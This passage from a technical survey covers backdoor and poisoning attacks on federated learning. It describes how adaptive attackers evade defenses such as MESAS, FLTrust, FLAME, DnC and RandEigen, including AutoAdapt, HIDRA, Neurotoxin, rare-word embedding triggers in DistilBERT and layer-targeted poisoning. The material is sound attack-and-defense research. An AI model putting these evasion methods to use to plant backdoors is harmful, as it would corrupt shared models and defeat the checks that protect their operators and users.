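The ranges are probably narrower than they need to be. If clean and honest models vary in the same way, an honest value falls inside the range of $k$ clean ones with probability $(k-1)/(k+1)$. This is 80% for nine malicious clients and 33% for two, the smallest number that gives a range. A narrow range is safe for the attacker but leaves less room for the backdoor. The range could also be in the wrong place if the malicious clients have unusual data.

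### What AutoAdapt got past, and at what cost

The main tests split CIFAR-10 evenly among 20 clients, nine of them (45%) malicious. Every client took part in every round, and an epoch was 40 batches. The backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. The metrics were the cosine and Euclidean distances between each client's model and the global model, measured over the whole network or layer by layer.

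| Metrics matched to clean models | Limits | Constrained training needed by AutoAdapt | Did a fixed $\alpha$ also work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, whole model | 2 | 4–7 batches | Yes, after a search |
| Cosine, last layer | 2 | 1–4 batches | Yes, after a search |
| Cosine, each of seven layers | 14 | 1–5 batches | No |
| Cosine and Euclidean, whole model | 4 | 5–15 batches | Yes, after a search |
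| Cosine and Euclidean, last layer | 4 | 2–4 batches | Yes, after a search |
| Cosine and Euclidean, each of seven layers | 28 | 2–4 epochs | No |

In the last case, AutoAdapt narrowly missed two of the 28 limits. The poisoned models had backdoor accuracies of 80% to 100%, and the averaged global model reached 100%. Layer-by-layer matching also worked on MNIST and GTSRB (a traffic-sign dataset), with two other network types, and with pixel-pattern and label-flipping backdoors. When half of each client's CIFAR-10 data came from one class, the matching took up to three epochs.

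Krauß and colleagues ran AutoAdapt against four actual defenses:

- Clustering by cosine distance separated the unadapted malicious models from the honest ones. After adaptation it dropped a single honest model, and backdoor accuracy was 100%.
- FoolsGold, which looks for suspiciously similar updates in the last layer, also let the adapted models through.
- Krum and Multi-Krum selected only malicious models, which again gave 100%.

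Each of these four defenses checks one kind of distance, over the whole model or the last layer. The older method, constrain-and-scale, also worked in those cases after a search, so the tests don't show that AutoAdapt beats any defense that constrain-and-scale couldn't. AutoAdapt's clear advantage was in matching every layer separately, which none of the four defenses requires. Krauß and colleagues argue that AutoAdapt could help against FLAME and FLTrust, but they did not run those attacks.

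The claimed 15-fold speed-up needs similar care because it compares nine runs of constrain-and-scale, one for each value of $\alpha$, with a single run of AutoAdapt. Ten epochs of training took a client 10.9 seconds without adaptation, 25.5 seconds with constrain-and-scale at a fixed $\alpha$, and 229 seconds for all nine values. AutoAdapt took 14.6 seconds with constraints in the last epoch only and 20.5 seconds with constraints in the last three. It is therefore 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as a single constrain-and-scale run, and most of that gain probably comes from switching the constraints on late. Each constrained epoch adds over three seconds for AutoAdapt, compared with about 1.5 for constrain-and-scale if its extra term is active in all ten epochs.

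### Who counts as an adaptive attacker

Krauß and colleagues object that papers on defenses use "adaptive attacker" for very different things or leave the term undefined, so readers cannot compare the papers' claims. They want AutoAdapt to replace constrain-and-scale as the baseline for testing. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) still finds no concrete definition in the literature. It notes that most work uses the term for an attacker who tunes an attack's parameters, while some uses it for one who switches to a different attack after disconnecting and reconnecting.

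The definition is tied to one optimizer, AutoAdapt, which needs a loss function with a usable gradient for every metric, as its designers acknowledge. A server could therefore defeat AutoAdapt by using a metric that has no gradient, but might still be vulnerable to an attacker using another method.

### The defender's reply: six metrics that interfere with one another

Some defenders answer that an attacker cannot satisfy enough metrics at the same time. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, built a detector called MESAS on this idea. It computes six numbers for each client's model and for each of its layers, all relative to the global model except the variance:

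- the cosine distance and the Euclidean distance;
- COUNT, the number of parameters that increased;
- VAR, the variance of the parameters;
- MIN and MAX, the smallest nonzero change and the largest change in any parameter.

For each metric, the server splits the clients' values at the median and tests whether the two sides are spread the same way. It also flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a test finds a significant difference, the server divides the values into two clusters and drops the clients in the smaller one. It repeats this until no test finds anything.

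Their attacker also improves on constrain-and-scale. It multiplies each metric's loss by a factor $\lambda_i$ so that all of them start at the same scale, and trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2+\dots).$$

It may also copy parameters from a clean model. The table shows backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with nine of 20 clients malicious and all of them participating. The global model had already trained for 50 clean rounds, and the backdoor was a pixel pattern.

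| Backdoor accuracy (%) | No defense | FoolsGold | FLAME | FLTrust | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of malicious clients' data poisoned | 42.9 | 1.9 | 79.2 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 30% poisoned, last layer copied from a clean model | 63.5 | 63.5 | 88.8 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% poisoned, Euclidean distance matched to clean models | 83.7 | 1.9 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 1.9 |
| 10% poisoned, clients' data randomly uneven | 77.4 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 2.4 |

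In every row, MESAS reduced backdoor accuracy to roughly what it was without an attack. Some of these attacks are less stealthy than others, though. Matching the Euclidean distance lowered the undefended model's main-task accuracy to 49%, while honest clients alone would have reached 64%.

The FLTrust column reports one of the few tests of that defense against an attacker who shaped its updates, and its margin shrank to nine points in the third row. FLTrust gave most clients trust scores between 0.001 and 0.03, far below the roughly 0.4 that Perifanis and Pavlidis measured for honest clients when training a single layer. If eleven honest clients score only 0.02 each, then by the sideways-push formula, nine attackers who know the server update can take 92% of the weight and push by 0.88 of the server update's length. When the attacker matched only the last layer to a clean update, FLTrust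 scored malicious updates higher than honest ones and gave seven of the eleven honest clients no weight, although the backdoor stayed weak.

### Whether the six metrics really leave no room

Krauß and Dmitrienko's attack on MESAS itself matched the cosine distance, the Euclidean distance, MIN and MAX together, but the backdoor then showed up in VAR and COUNT. In a few experiments they matched VAR too, which severely reduced main-task accuracy, but they never matched COUNT. They explain that COUNT depends on the sign of each parameter's change, and the sign function has a gradient of zero, so training cannot adjust COUNT.

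That obstacle is specific to gradient training. An attacker could replace the sign with a smooth approximation or edit the model after training. Suppose four parameters change by $0.5$, $-0.001$, $-0.002$ and $0.3$, so COUNT is 2. Reversing the signs of the two tiny changes raises COUNT to 4. The absolute changes stay the same, so the Euclidean distance, MIN and MAX do not change, and the model moves by only 0.0045, under 1% of the update's length. In a network with millions of parameters, many probably change very little in a round, which would let an attacker set COUNT almost freely. Krauß and Dmitrienko discuss several other ways of combining the losses, including one that searches for the best trade-off among them and produced broken models, but they don't discuss this kind of edit. If it works, VAR is the only metric the attacker still has to match, and MESAS's claim depends on how much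 accuracy the attacker loses by matching it.

Their attacker also used a single fixed $\alpha$. Krauß and colleagues later found that models trained with a fixed $\alpha$ showed abnormal spikes in their smallest and largest parameter changes, which MIN and MAX are meant to catch. AutoAdapt mostly avoided those spikes. The AutoAdapt paper reports no attack on MESAS, although the two papers share two authors.

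MESAS can also reject many honest clients. In a test with a backdoor whose poisoned images keep their correct labels, its reported error rate implies that it rejected nine of the eleven honest clients. It still removed the backdoor, but only two clients contributed to the new global model. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute the rejections to an honest outlier in a round where almost half the clients were malicious.

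### Later tests of multi-metric detectors

*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) proposed Multi-Metrics, another detector of this type, which combines several metrics and adjusts their weights dynamically. Fenaux and colleagues report defeating it with an optimization-based attack in which the attacker sees all the honest updates. They note that Krauß and Dmitrienko's attacker did not use the honest updates, and they expect MESAS to be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but they could not test this because the MESAS code is not public. Their result doesn't show how Multi-Metrics would perform against an attacker who has to estimate honest ranges from its own clients.

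Newer detectors have mostly been tested only against their designers' own attacks. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tests its detector, FeRA, against an attacker who combines four evasions: cutting the update's norm by 75%, blending in 30% of an honest direction, increasing the attack gradually over ten rounds and adapting its scaling to honest clients. Backdoor accuracy ranged from 0.12% to 10.92% across five datasets. The paper attributes these low figures partly to the evasions, which weaken the malicious updates. Using preset amounts of clipping and blending is also a much weaker form of adaptation than searching for the strongest backdoor that still passes the detector.

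*MARS* (2025) argues that distances and angles are only loosely related to backdoors, so its defense estimates how strongly each neuron contributes to a backdoor, which it calls backdoor energy. The adaptive attacker added a term to its loss to minimize this energy, as in constrain-and-scale, but malicious models still differed clearly from honest ones. Here too, the outcome depends on how well the attacker balanced the added term against the rest of its loss.

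The most recent result is more favorable to the defender. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tests an attack called CovertLayers, which plants its backdoor in the layers most important to the backdoor while limiting the traces that the defense, FedMAST, looks for. Limiting these traces had not made the attack harmless, since it still worked against plain averaging, Multi-Krum and a newer filter called AlignIns, and FLAME only partly suppressed it. FedMAST rejected every malicious update and kept backdoor accuracy below 1%.

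## Spectral filters and attacks in high dimensions

MESAS and similar detectors take several measurements of each client's model, whereas a server using a spectral filter measures how much the updates vary across clients in each direction. This makes it harder for malicious clients to hide by each resembling an honest one, because pushing together in one direction raises the variance in that direction.

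### Why a shared push adds variance

Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the updates is malicious and their average lies at a distance $D$ from the honest average. The average of all the updates then moves by $b = \delta D$. Along the line between the two averages, the gap contributes a variance of

$$\delta(1-\delta)D^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,b^2 .$$

Shifting the average by 1 adds a variance of 4 when 20% of clients are malicious and 99 when 1% are, because fewer malicious clients must send updates farther from the rest to have the same effect.

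The server can compute the direction in which the updates vary most (the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix) and drop the updates that lie farthest along it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) applied this idea to centralized training, removing suspicious training examples before retraining the model.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, adapted the method to untargeted attacks on federated learning and called it Divide-and-Conquer, or DnC. In each round the server does the following:

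1. It picks a random set of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, and keeps only those entries of each update.
2. It subtracts the average $\mu$ of these shortened updates $\tilde u_i$ and finds the direction $v$ of greatest variance.
3. It gives each client the score $s_i = \langle \tilde u_i-\mu,\,v\rangle^2$.
4. It drops the clients with the highest scores. By default it drops as many as it expects to be malicious.
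5. It can repeat these steps with new random parameters. It then averages the full updates of the clients that survived every repetition. The main tests used a single pass.

For example, four honest clients send $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, whose average is $(2,0)$. Two malicious clients both send $(-1,3)$, which moves the average of all six to $(1,1)$. The direction of greatest variance is $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, where the variance is 4.33, compared with 0.5 among the honest clients alone. The honest clients score 0.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and each malicious client scores 8. The server drops the two malicious clients and recovers $(2,0)$.

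If the malicious clients send $(1.5, 0.5)$ instead, the direction of greatest variance stays the same, but they score only 0.22, while the honest clients that sent $(2,-1)$ and $(3,0)$ score 0.89. The server drops those two honest clients, and the average of the rest is $(1.5, 0.5)$, exactly what the attacker sent. Plain averaging would have given $(1.83, 0.17)$. The filter stopped the earlier, larger attack, but it tripled the effect of this one because it removed the honest clients whose updates were farthest from the attacker's.

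Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give a condition under which the filter works. If neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction, projecting on $v$ separates the groups, apart from a small share of each, whenever

$$D^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\delta}.$$

With 20% malicious clients, the condition requires a gap of at least $5.5\sigma$ between the mean malicious and mean benign updates. An attacker just below this threshold can move a plain average by about $1.1\sigma$ per round. The paper argues that updates close enough to escape the condition do no harm, but its evidence for this is experimental.

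Random sampling can also widen the gap that the filter misses. A sample of 10,000 out of a million parameters keeps about a tenth of the length of a push spread evenly across all of them. If honest updates vary equally in every direction, sampling doesn't reduce their variance in any one direction, so the attacker can push ten times as far before the condition holds. This effect is smaller if honest updates vary mainly in a few directions that each involve many parameters. An attacker can also change only parameters that the sample will probably miss.

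### The adaptive attack on DnC

The adaptive attacker in the DnC paper knows the algorithm and every honest update but not which parameters the server will sample. All malicious clients send

$$u = \bar u + \gamma p,$$

where $\bar u$ is the honest average and $p$ a fixed harmful direction, such as the reverse of $\bar u$. The attacker searches for the multiplier $\gamma$ that gets the most malicious updates accepted. Taken alone, that objective would favor $\gamma=0$, which does no harm, but the paper says that the search looks for the most damaging value.

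In the tests on IID data, 20% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. The older rules in the last column include Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and the median.

| Loss of main-task accuracy (points) | Accuracy without attack (%) | DnC, strongest attack built for other rules | DnC, adaptive attack | Best older rule, attack tailored to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 |
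| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase | 92.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 96.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The advantage on CIFAR-10 is large. When the server sampled 10 of the 50 clients per round, the adaptive attack lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 4.1 points. These figures use the highest accuracy reached in any round, as do Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for norm clipping.

DnC does much worse on non-IID data. On FEMNIST, where it reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack, the adaptive attack lowered accuracy by 78.6 points. Min-Sum, an attack that doesn't use the server's rule, lowered it by 79.3. Honest non-IID updates point in many directions, so a malicious push no longer stands out. Attackers who had to estimate the honest updates from their own clients' data did far less damage, at most 12.7 points. In that setting the adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only 10.2 points,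 less than an attack tailored to another rule, so its search probably didn't come close to finding the strongest attack. Mixing the updates at random before filtering, which should make non-IID updates more alike, raised the largest drop these weaker attackers caused from 12.7 to 79.1 points.

Later work has not removed this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues combined a spectral method with Krum's selection of close neighbors and tested it on very uneven CIFAR-10 data. The combination did well against attacks that steer the model steadily in one direction. It had little advantage over simpler rules against mislabeled data and Min-Max, where the malicious updates were spectrally indistinguishable from honest ones.

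The adaptive attack also had all its clients push the same way, which is the pattern DnC detects best. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe a simple alternative that uses two perpendicular directions. One malicious client sends a decoy very far out in the first direction, and the others send updates 2% as far out in the second. The decoy determines the direction of greatest variance, so DnC drops it and keeps all the other malicious updates. By scaling up all the malicious updates, the attacker can move the average as far as they like. Choudhary and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 parameters in one training step, but didn't measure the loss of accuracy.

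Clipping the updates first would help, as it would with the decoys against EnCAgg. With 20 malicious clients among 100, the 19 that push must stay below about a quarter of the decoy's distance, or the direction they push in will have the greatest variance. If clipping limits the decoy's distance, those 19 clients can shift the average by at most roughly a twentieth of the clipping limit.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters

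The two-direction attack works because DnC never looks for a second direction after dropping the decoy. Stronger filters from robust statistics recompute the direction after every removal:

1. The server computes the greatest variance of the updates in any direction.
2. If this is below a threshold $T$, the server averages the updates and stops.
3. Otherwise, it removes the updates that lie far along that direction, or lowers their weights, and returns to the first step.

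The threshold is usually 4.5 to 9 times $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the greatest variance among honest updates. When the server stops, the variance formula limits the attacker. If malicious updates still make up a fraction $\delta$ of what remains, they can move the average by at most

$$b \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,T} .$$

With 20% malicious clients and $T = 4.5\sigma^2$, this bound is about $1.06\sigma$, and mistakenly dropping some honest updates adds an error of similar order. The number of parameters $d$ does not appear in the bound. Rules that treat each parameter separately, such as trimmed mean, lack this property because an attacker can shift every parameter by a small amount, and $d$ equal shifts add up to a distance $\sqrt d$ times as long as a single shift, or 1,000 times for a million parameters.

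Spectral filters are slow in high dimensions because the covariance matrix has $d\times d$ entries, and finding its top eigenvector exactly takes time proportional to $d^3$. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic scaling, a single pass for their CIFAR-10 network of 1.7 million parameters would take about 23 years.

### HIDRA and the price of chunks

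Practical versions avoid this cost by cutting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters, filtering each chunk separately and joining the results. HIDRA, the main attack of Choudhary and colleagues, exploits the cuts. In every chunk, all malicious clients send the same values, displaced from the honest average toward zero and beyond by

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{T-\sigma^2}{\delta^2+\delta(1-\delta)^2}} .$$

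At this distance $D$, the variance in the chunk reaches the threshold $T$ but does not exceed it, so the server removes nothing. With 20% malicious clients and $T=4.5\sigma^2$, $D$ is about $4.5\sigma$ and the chunk's average moves by about $0.9\sigma$.

The CIFAR-10 network has 1,700 chunks. Shifts in separate chunks are perpendicular, so together they move the model by $0.9\sigma\times\sqrt{1700}\approx 37\sigma$. The guarantee holds within each chunk but not for the whole update, where the error again grows with $\sqrt d$. A filter applied to whole updates would easily detect the attack if honest updates varied independently across chunks, because the malicious ones would lie about $187\sigma$ from the honest average.

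Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA with 100 clients, IID data and 20% of the clients malicious in every round. Against a chunked filter, it cut accuracy from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. When the attackers knew only their own clean updates, HIDRA still reduced accuracy by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST with 5% of clients malicious, and by a little over 20 points on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious.

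Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computing bottleneck is fundamental, since a fast, strong filter would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance for a certain class of inputs. This argument has less force in federated learning than it appears, because updates from $n$ clients can vary in at most $n-1$ directions. The server can therefore find the direction of greatest variance from an $n\times n$ table of inner products between updates. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, filling the table takes about 17 billion multiplications, or seconds of work. Choudhary and colleagues mention approximate methods that need a similar amount of computation but did not test a filter that uses one on whole updates.

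### RandEigen, a filter without chunks

Two of HIDRA's designers later helped build a replacement filter, RandEigen, described in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). RandEigen multiplies each whole update by a random matrix, which compresses it to a short vector while roughly preserving distances. For a network of 262,000 parameters, the short vector has about 1,250 entries. The filter then finds the direction of greatest variance among the short vectors and removes each client with a probability proportional to its distance along that direction. It stops when the greatest variance stops changing, when it reaches a maximum number of passes, or when only a fraction $1-5\delta$ of the clients remains, so an attacker has no fixed threshold to aim at.

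The table shows main-task accuracy with 20% malicious clients running HIDRA. The image tests used 100 clients, and the test on the sentiment dataset SST2 used 20 clients to fine-tune the language model BERT.

| Main-task accuracy (%) | RandEigen, no attack | Plain average, HIDRA | Chunked filter, HIDRA | RandEigen, HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 |
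| SST2 | 92.5 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 |

RandEigen also took about 2 seconds per round on the image tasks, compared with more than 30 for the chunked filter. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) has since adopted RandEigen for its training system.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the phrase "near-optimal" suggests. For malicious fractions up to one twelfth, Lee and colleagues bound the expected error by

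$$\sqrt{20}\,\Big(\frac{2}{\delta}+2\Big)\,\sigma .$$

RandEigen's bound doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, but it gets worse as the fraction of attackers falls, from $116\sigma$ at one twelfth to about $900\sigma$ at 1%. With one twelfth of clients malicious, HIDRA's push against a chunked filter would be about $23\sigma$ on the CIFAR-10 network. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RandEigen is safer for a network of that size, and the evidence for it is experimental.

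HIDRA was a poor test of RandEigen, though, because its updates were tailored to the threshold and chunks of the older filters. An attacker who adapted to RandEigen would probably stay close to the honest average and let the filter remove honest clients. Each pass removes the farthest client and has a one-half chance of removing a client at half that distance. If honest distances follow a bell curve, a pass over 100 clients removes about 30 of the honest ones, while identical malicious updates near the center almost all survive. With 20 malicious clients among 100, the attackers would outnumber the honest clients after about four passes. The minimum number of remaining clients should prevent this, but it is $1-5\times0.2=0$ at a malicious fraction of 20%. The variance is also unlikely to settle while the filter keeps removing clients.

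Lee and colleagues' federated tests include no attacks that work this way, but they warn that limiting the error in each round may not stop attacks that move the model only slightly at a time. A backdoor on rare inputs gets past norm clipping by moving the model in such small steps.

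## Backdoors confined to a few layers or coordinates

Norm clipping, FLTrust's trust score and FLAME's clustering each rely on one or two measurements of a client's whole update. A harmful change in a small part of the update barely affects those measurements, so an attacker can poison that part and keep the rest similar to an honest client's update.

### How much a whole-vector score misses

Take an honest update with a million entries, each 0.001 in size, so that its norm is 1. An attacker picks 10,000 of the entries (1%), reverses them and multiplies them by $k$. The new norm is $\sqrt{0.99+0.01k^2}$, and the cosine similarity with the original update is

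$$\frac{0.99-0.01k}{\sqrt{0.99+0.01k^2}} .$$

The trust scores in the table hold if the honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the server update and this agreement is spread evenly over the entries.

| Factor $k$ | Norm | Cosine with the honest update | Trust score (honest: 0.40) | Share of length in the altered 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 29% |
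| 5 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 71% |

At a factor of 5, FLTrust would reduce the client's weight by only about 15%, although the altered entries account for nearly half of the update's length. A score computed on those entries alone would be $-0.4$ at every factor, but the server doesn't know which entries were altered.

Concentrating the change also weakens clipping. In the inequality $fM > (n-f)\,r$, the resistance $r$ is at most the length of the honest average within the attacked coordinates. If that average is spread evenly, its length within 1% of the coordinates is a tenth of its total length, so the attacker may need only about a tenth as many malicious clients. It needs fewer still if it chooses coordinates that honest clients hardly change.

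### Neurotoxin avoids the coordinates that honest clients change most

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors on rare inputs. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, looked for rarely used parameters instead. They rely on the observation that a few coordinates hold most of the length of a typical gradient. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It takes the last change to the global model as an estimate of where honest clients will move next.
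2. It marks the $k$% of coordinates that changed most.
3. It trains on poisoned data and sets the gradient to zero in the marked coordinates at every step.
4. It sends the result, within the server's norm limit.

Suppose the last global change was $(0.9, 0.4, 0.02, -0.01)$. The first entry accounts for 83% of its squared length. If the attacker sets the first entry of its poisoned gradient to zero, $(-0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6)$ becomes $(0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6)$ and keeps 84% of its length.

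The text of Neurotoxin describes training only the bottom $k$% of coordinates, but its pseudocode blocks the top $k$%, and the attack worked best when $k$ was small. Under the pseudocode, an attacker with $k$ at 1% still trains 99% of the coordinates, so the backdoor is not confined to a few.

The goal is to make the backdoor last, since honest clients' training normally erases it once the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues measured how many rounds backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% after the last attack. In every experiment, the server clipped updates to the smallest limit that did not slow training. The figures below are for next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with one malicious client in each attack round.

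| Test | Attack rounds | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Without added noise | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.001 | 40 | 13 | 41 |

Neurotoxin helped most with the one-word trigger, a common word whose parameters honest clients update all the time. Noise shortened the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan by about 41% and the ordinary backdoor's by about 24%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest updates already disturb the ordinary backdoor, so extra noise has relatively little further effect.

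They count malicious updates as a share of all updates in training, which gives about 0.2% to 1% in most tests and 0.05% in the test with 100 clients per round. In the attack rounds, however, the share was 10% (or 1% with 100 clients per round). If those rounds were consecutive, as they appear to have been, an attacker who relied on random selection would need to control about 10% of all clients to be present that often.

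Neurotoxin also does not help an attacker insert a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues say it may fail wherever the ordinary backdoor cannot succeed for even one round. Lycklama and colleagues found such failures on digits and CIFAR-10, where a tight norm limit stopped Neurotoxin on common targets. Besides clipping and noise, the Neurotoxin experiments covered a detector based on reconstruction error, which failed, and SparseFed. They did not cover FLTrust, FLAME or DnC.

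### Words that honest clients never type

Language models contain an extreme case of unused coordinates, the embeddings of rare words. An embedding is a vector that the model stores for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and training changes it mainly when that word appears in the text. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) uses strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. The malicious client first trains honestly on its own data. It then trains only the trigger's embedding, using sentences that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label.

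Yoo and Kwak's model, DistilBERT, has about 66 million parameters, of which one embedding accounts for 768. Honest clients send changes of almost zero for those 768, so averaging shrinks the malicious change but honest updates barely counteract it. The backdoor must still work as the rest of the model changes, so Yoo and Kwak train the embedding against several recent global models at once and average the gradients, giving more weight to the newer models. They call this gradient ensembling.

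The experiments had 100 clients, with ten participating in each round. With 1% of all clients malicious, backdoor accuracy on a 20-topic news classification task was 86.9% to 98.4%, and it was highest when the clients' data differed most. With 0.5% malicious, backdoor accuracy on SST2 was 98% to 99%. Gradient ensembling contributed 1 to 10 percentage points of this. Even with 0.1% malicious, or one poisoned update every 100 rounds, backdoor accuracy on SST2 exceeded 90%.

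Yoo and Kwak report that the backdoors also persist, with lower accuracy, under norm clipping and under added noise. Honest clients' updates do almost nothing to counteract them, as with Wang and colleagues' rare images, so a tighter norm limit slows the attacker but does not stop it.

The same property should make this backdoor easy to remove with the coordinate-wise median. If nine clients in ten send zero for a parameter, the median is zero, whatever the tenth sends. But the median would also stop the model from learning any word that only a minority of clients use, which is a serious drawback for a keyboard app. A server could instead freeze the embeddings of strings that no user has reason to type, though that wouldn't stop an attacker who chose a rare but genuine word.

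### Finding the layers that carry a backdoor

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, confine the poison to whole layers. Their attacker finds the right ones by swapping layers between two models:

1. It trains the global model on clean data to get a benign model, then trains that further on poisoned data to get a malicious one.
2. It replaces one layer of the malicious model with the benign version and measures how far backdoor accuracy falls. It repeats this for every layer and ranks the layers by the drop.
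3. Starting from the top of the ranking, it copies malicious layers into the benign model until that model reaches 95% of the malicious model's backdoor accuracy. The copied layers are the backdoor-critical ones.

*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) builds its attack on the same procedure.

To poison a round, the attacker takes the critical layers from the malicious model and every other layer from the average of its own clean models. It then simulates the server's filter on those clean models and removes critical layers until the update passes. A factor $\lambda$ blends the poisoned layers with the clean average. When the attacker doesn't expect a filter, it prepares for a strict one such as FLAME or Multi-Krum.

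The critical layers are few but not always small. Pattern triggers consistently made the last layer critical in ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, and that layer has only about 5,000 weights. In the five-layer network used for Fashion-MNIST, the critical layer appears to be the first fully connected one, which by the published architecture holds about 98% of the parameters. The attack could hardly have evaded detection there by changing only a small part of the vector, so its success on that network probably comes from the blending ($\lambda = 0.5$) and the averaging.

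Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and each of the 200 training rounds used a sample of ten clients, exactly one of them malicious. The backdoor trigger was a stamped square, and the plain attack, included for comparison, trained on it without disguise. Each cell gives average backdoor accuracy on IID data, first for the plain attack and then for the layer-wise one.

| Average backdoor accuracy (%), plain / layer-wise | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Fashion-MNIST, small network |
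|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.1 / 93.8 | 70.2 / 95.4 | 100.0 / 80.8 |
| FLTrust | 85.9 / 86.0 | 67.1 / 56.9 | 98.5 / 91.4 |
| FLAME | 2.6 / 82.9 | 3.3 / 89.4 | 0.5 / 90.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.5 / 94.4 | 3.2 / 95.2 | 0.1 / 82.5 |

FLAME's failure here is more convincing than its failure against Yang and colleagues' attack, because Zhuang and colleagues used the published clustering settings and noise level. On ResNet18, the server accepted the malicious client in 99% of rounds and each honest one in only 59%, so the filter raised the attacker's share of the average from 10% to about 16%. Under Multi-Krum, which averaged four updates per round, an accepted attacker had a quarter of the weight. Under FLAME, main-task accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks was three to four percentage points lower with this attack than with the plain attack.

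A control experiment supports the choice of critical layers. When the attacker poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers, FLAME still accepted 98.5% of its updates, but backdoor accuracy was 3% on VGG19 and 46% on ResNet18. Confining the poison to a few layers was not necessary to get past FLAME, however. An attack on the whole ResNet18 model, with a loss term that kept the model close to the global one, reached 94% backdoor accuracy against FLAME, compared with 90% for the layer-wise attack. The whole-model attack reached only 3% against Multi-Krum, but this comparison was not entirely fair, because the attack's loss measured distance from the global model, whereas Krum measures distance from other clients' updates.

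FLTrust fell furthest short of its reputation. The plain backdoor, which was not designed to evade any defense, succeeded on all three networks, and the layer-wise version did no better on average. Cao and colleagues had measured backdoor accuracy of at most 3%, but their backdoor depended on scaling, which FLTrust cancels. Here the malicious client trained on data that was half clean and did not scale its update, so the update probably pointed about as close to the server update as an honest one. Honest data also does not counteract a backdoor triggered by a stamped square. These attacks succeeded even though Zhuang and colleagues had enlarged the root dataset from 100 to 300 examples.

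The attack's success depends on how often the attacker takes part. Against FLAME and Multi-Krum, it worked when 2% of all clients were malicious, which meant one poisoned update every five rounds, but it failed at 1%. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that averaging with honest updates neutralizes the backdoor at the lower rate.

### The poison pill

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, cut the poisoned part down further, to a thin path through the network that they call a pill. Their method wraps around an existing attack, and they mostly tested attacks that ruin accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. It has three stages:

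1. Construction. The pill has one neuron (or channel) in each layer, except in the last two, where it has one per class. The attacker picks a random starting neuron and in each later layer chooses the neurons with the largest total weight from those already chosen.
2. Poisoning. The malicious clients pool their data and train a model for extra epochs. The attacker applies an existing attack to that model's update and keeps only the values inside the pill.
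3. Injection. For every other parameter, the attacker sends the average of its clients' clean updates. It also pushes the connections between the pill and the rest of the network toward zero, so that clean training doesn't dilute the poison.

In the Fashion-MNIST network, the pill has about 280 of roughly 140,000 weights, or 0.2%. The attacker also pushes other connections toward zero. Based on the layer sizes, there are about 15,000 of these, or 11% of the network, so the attack changes much more than the pill.

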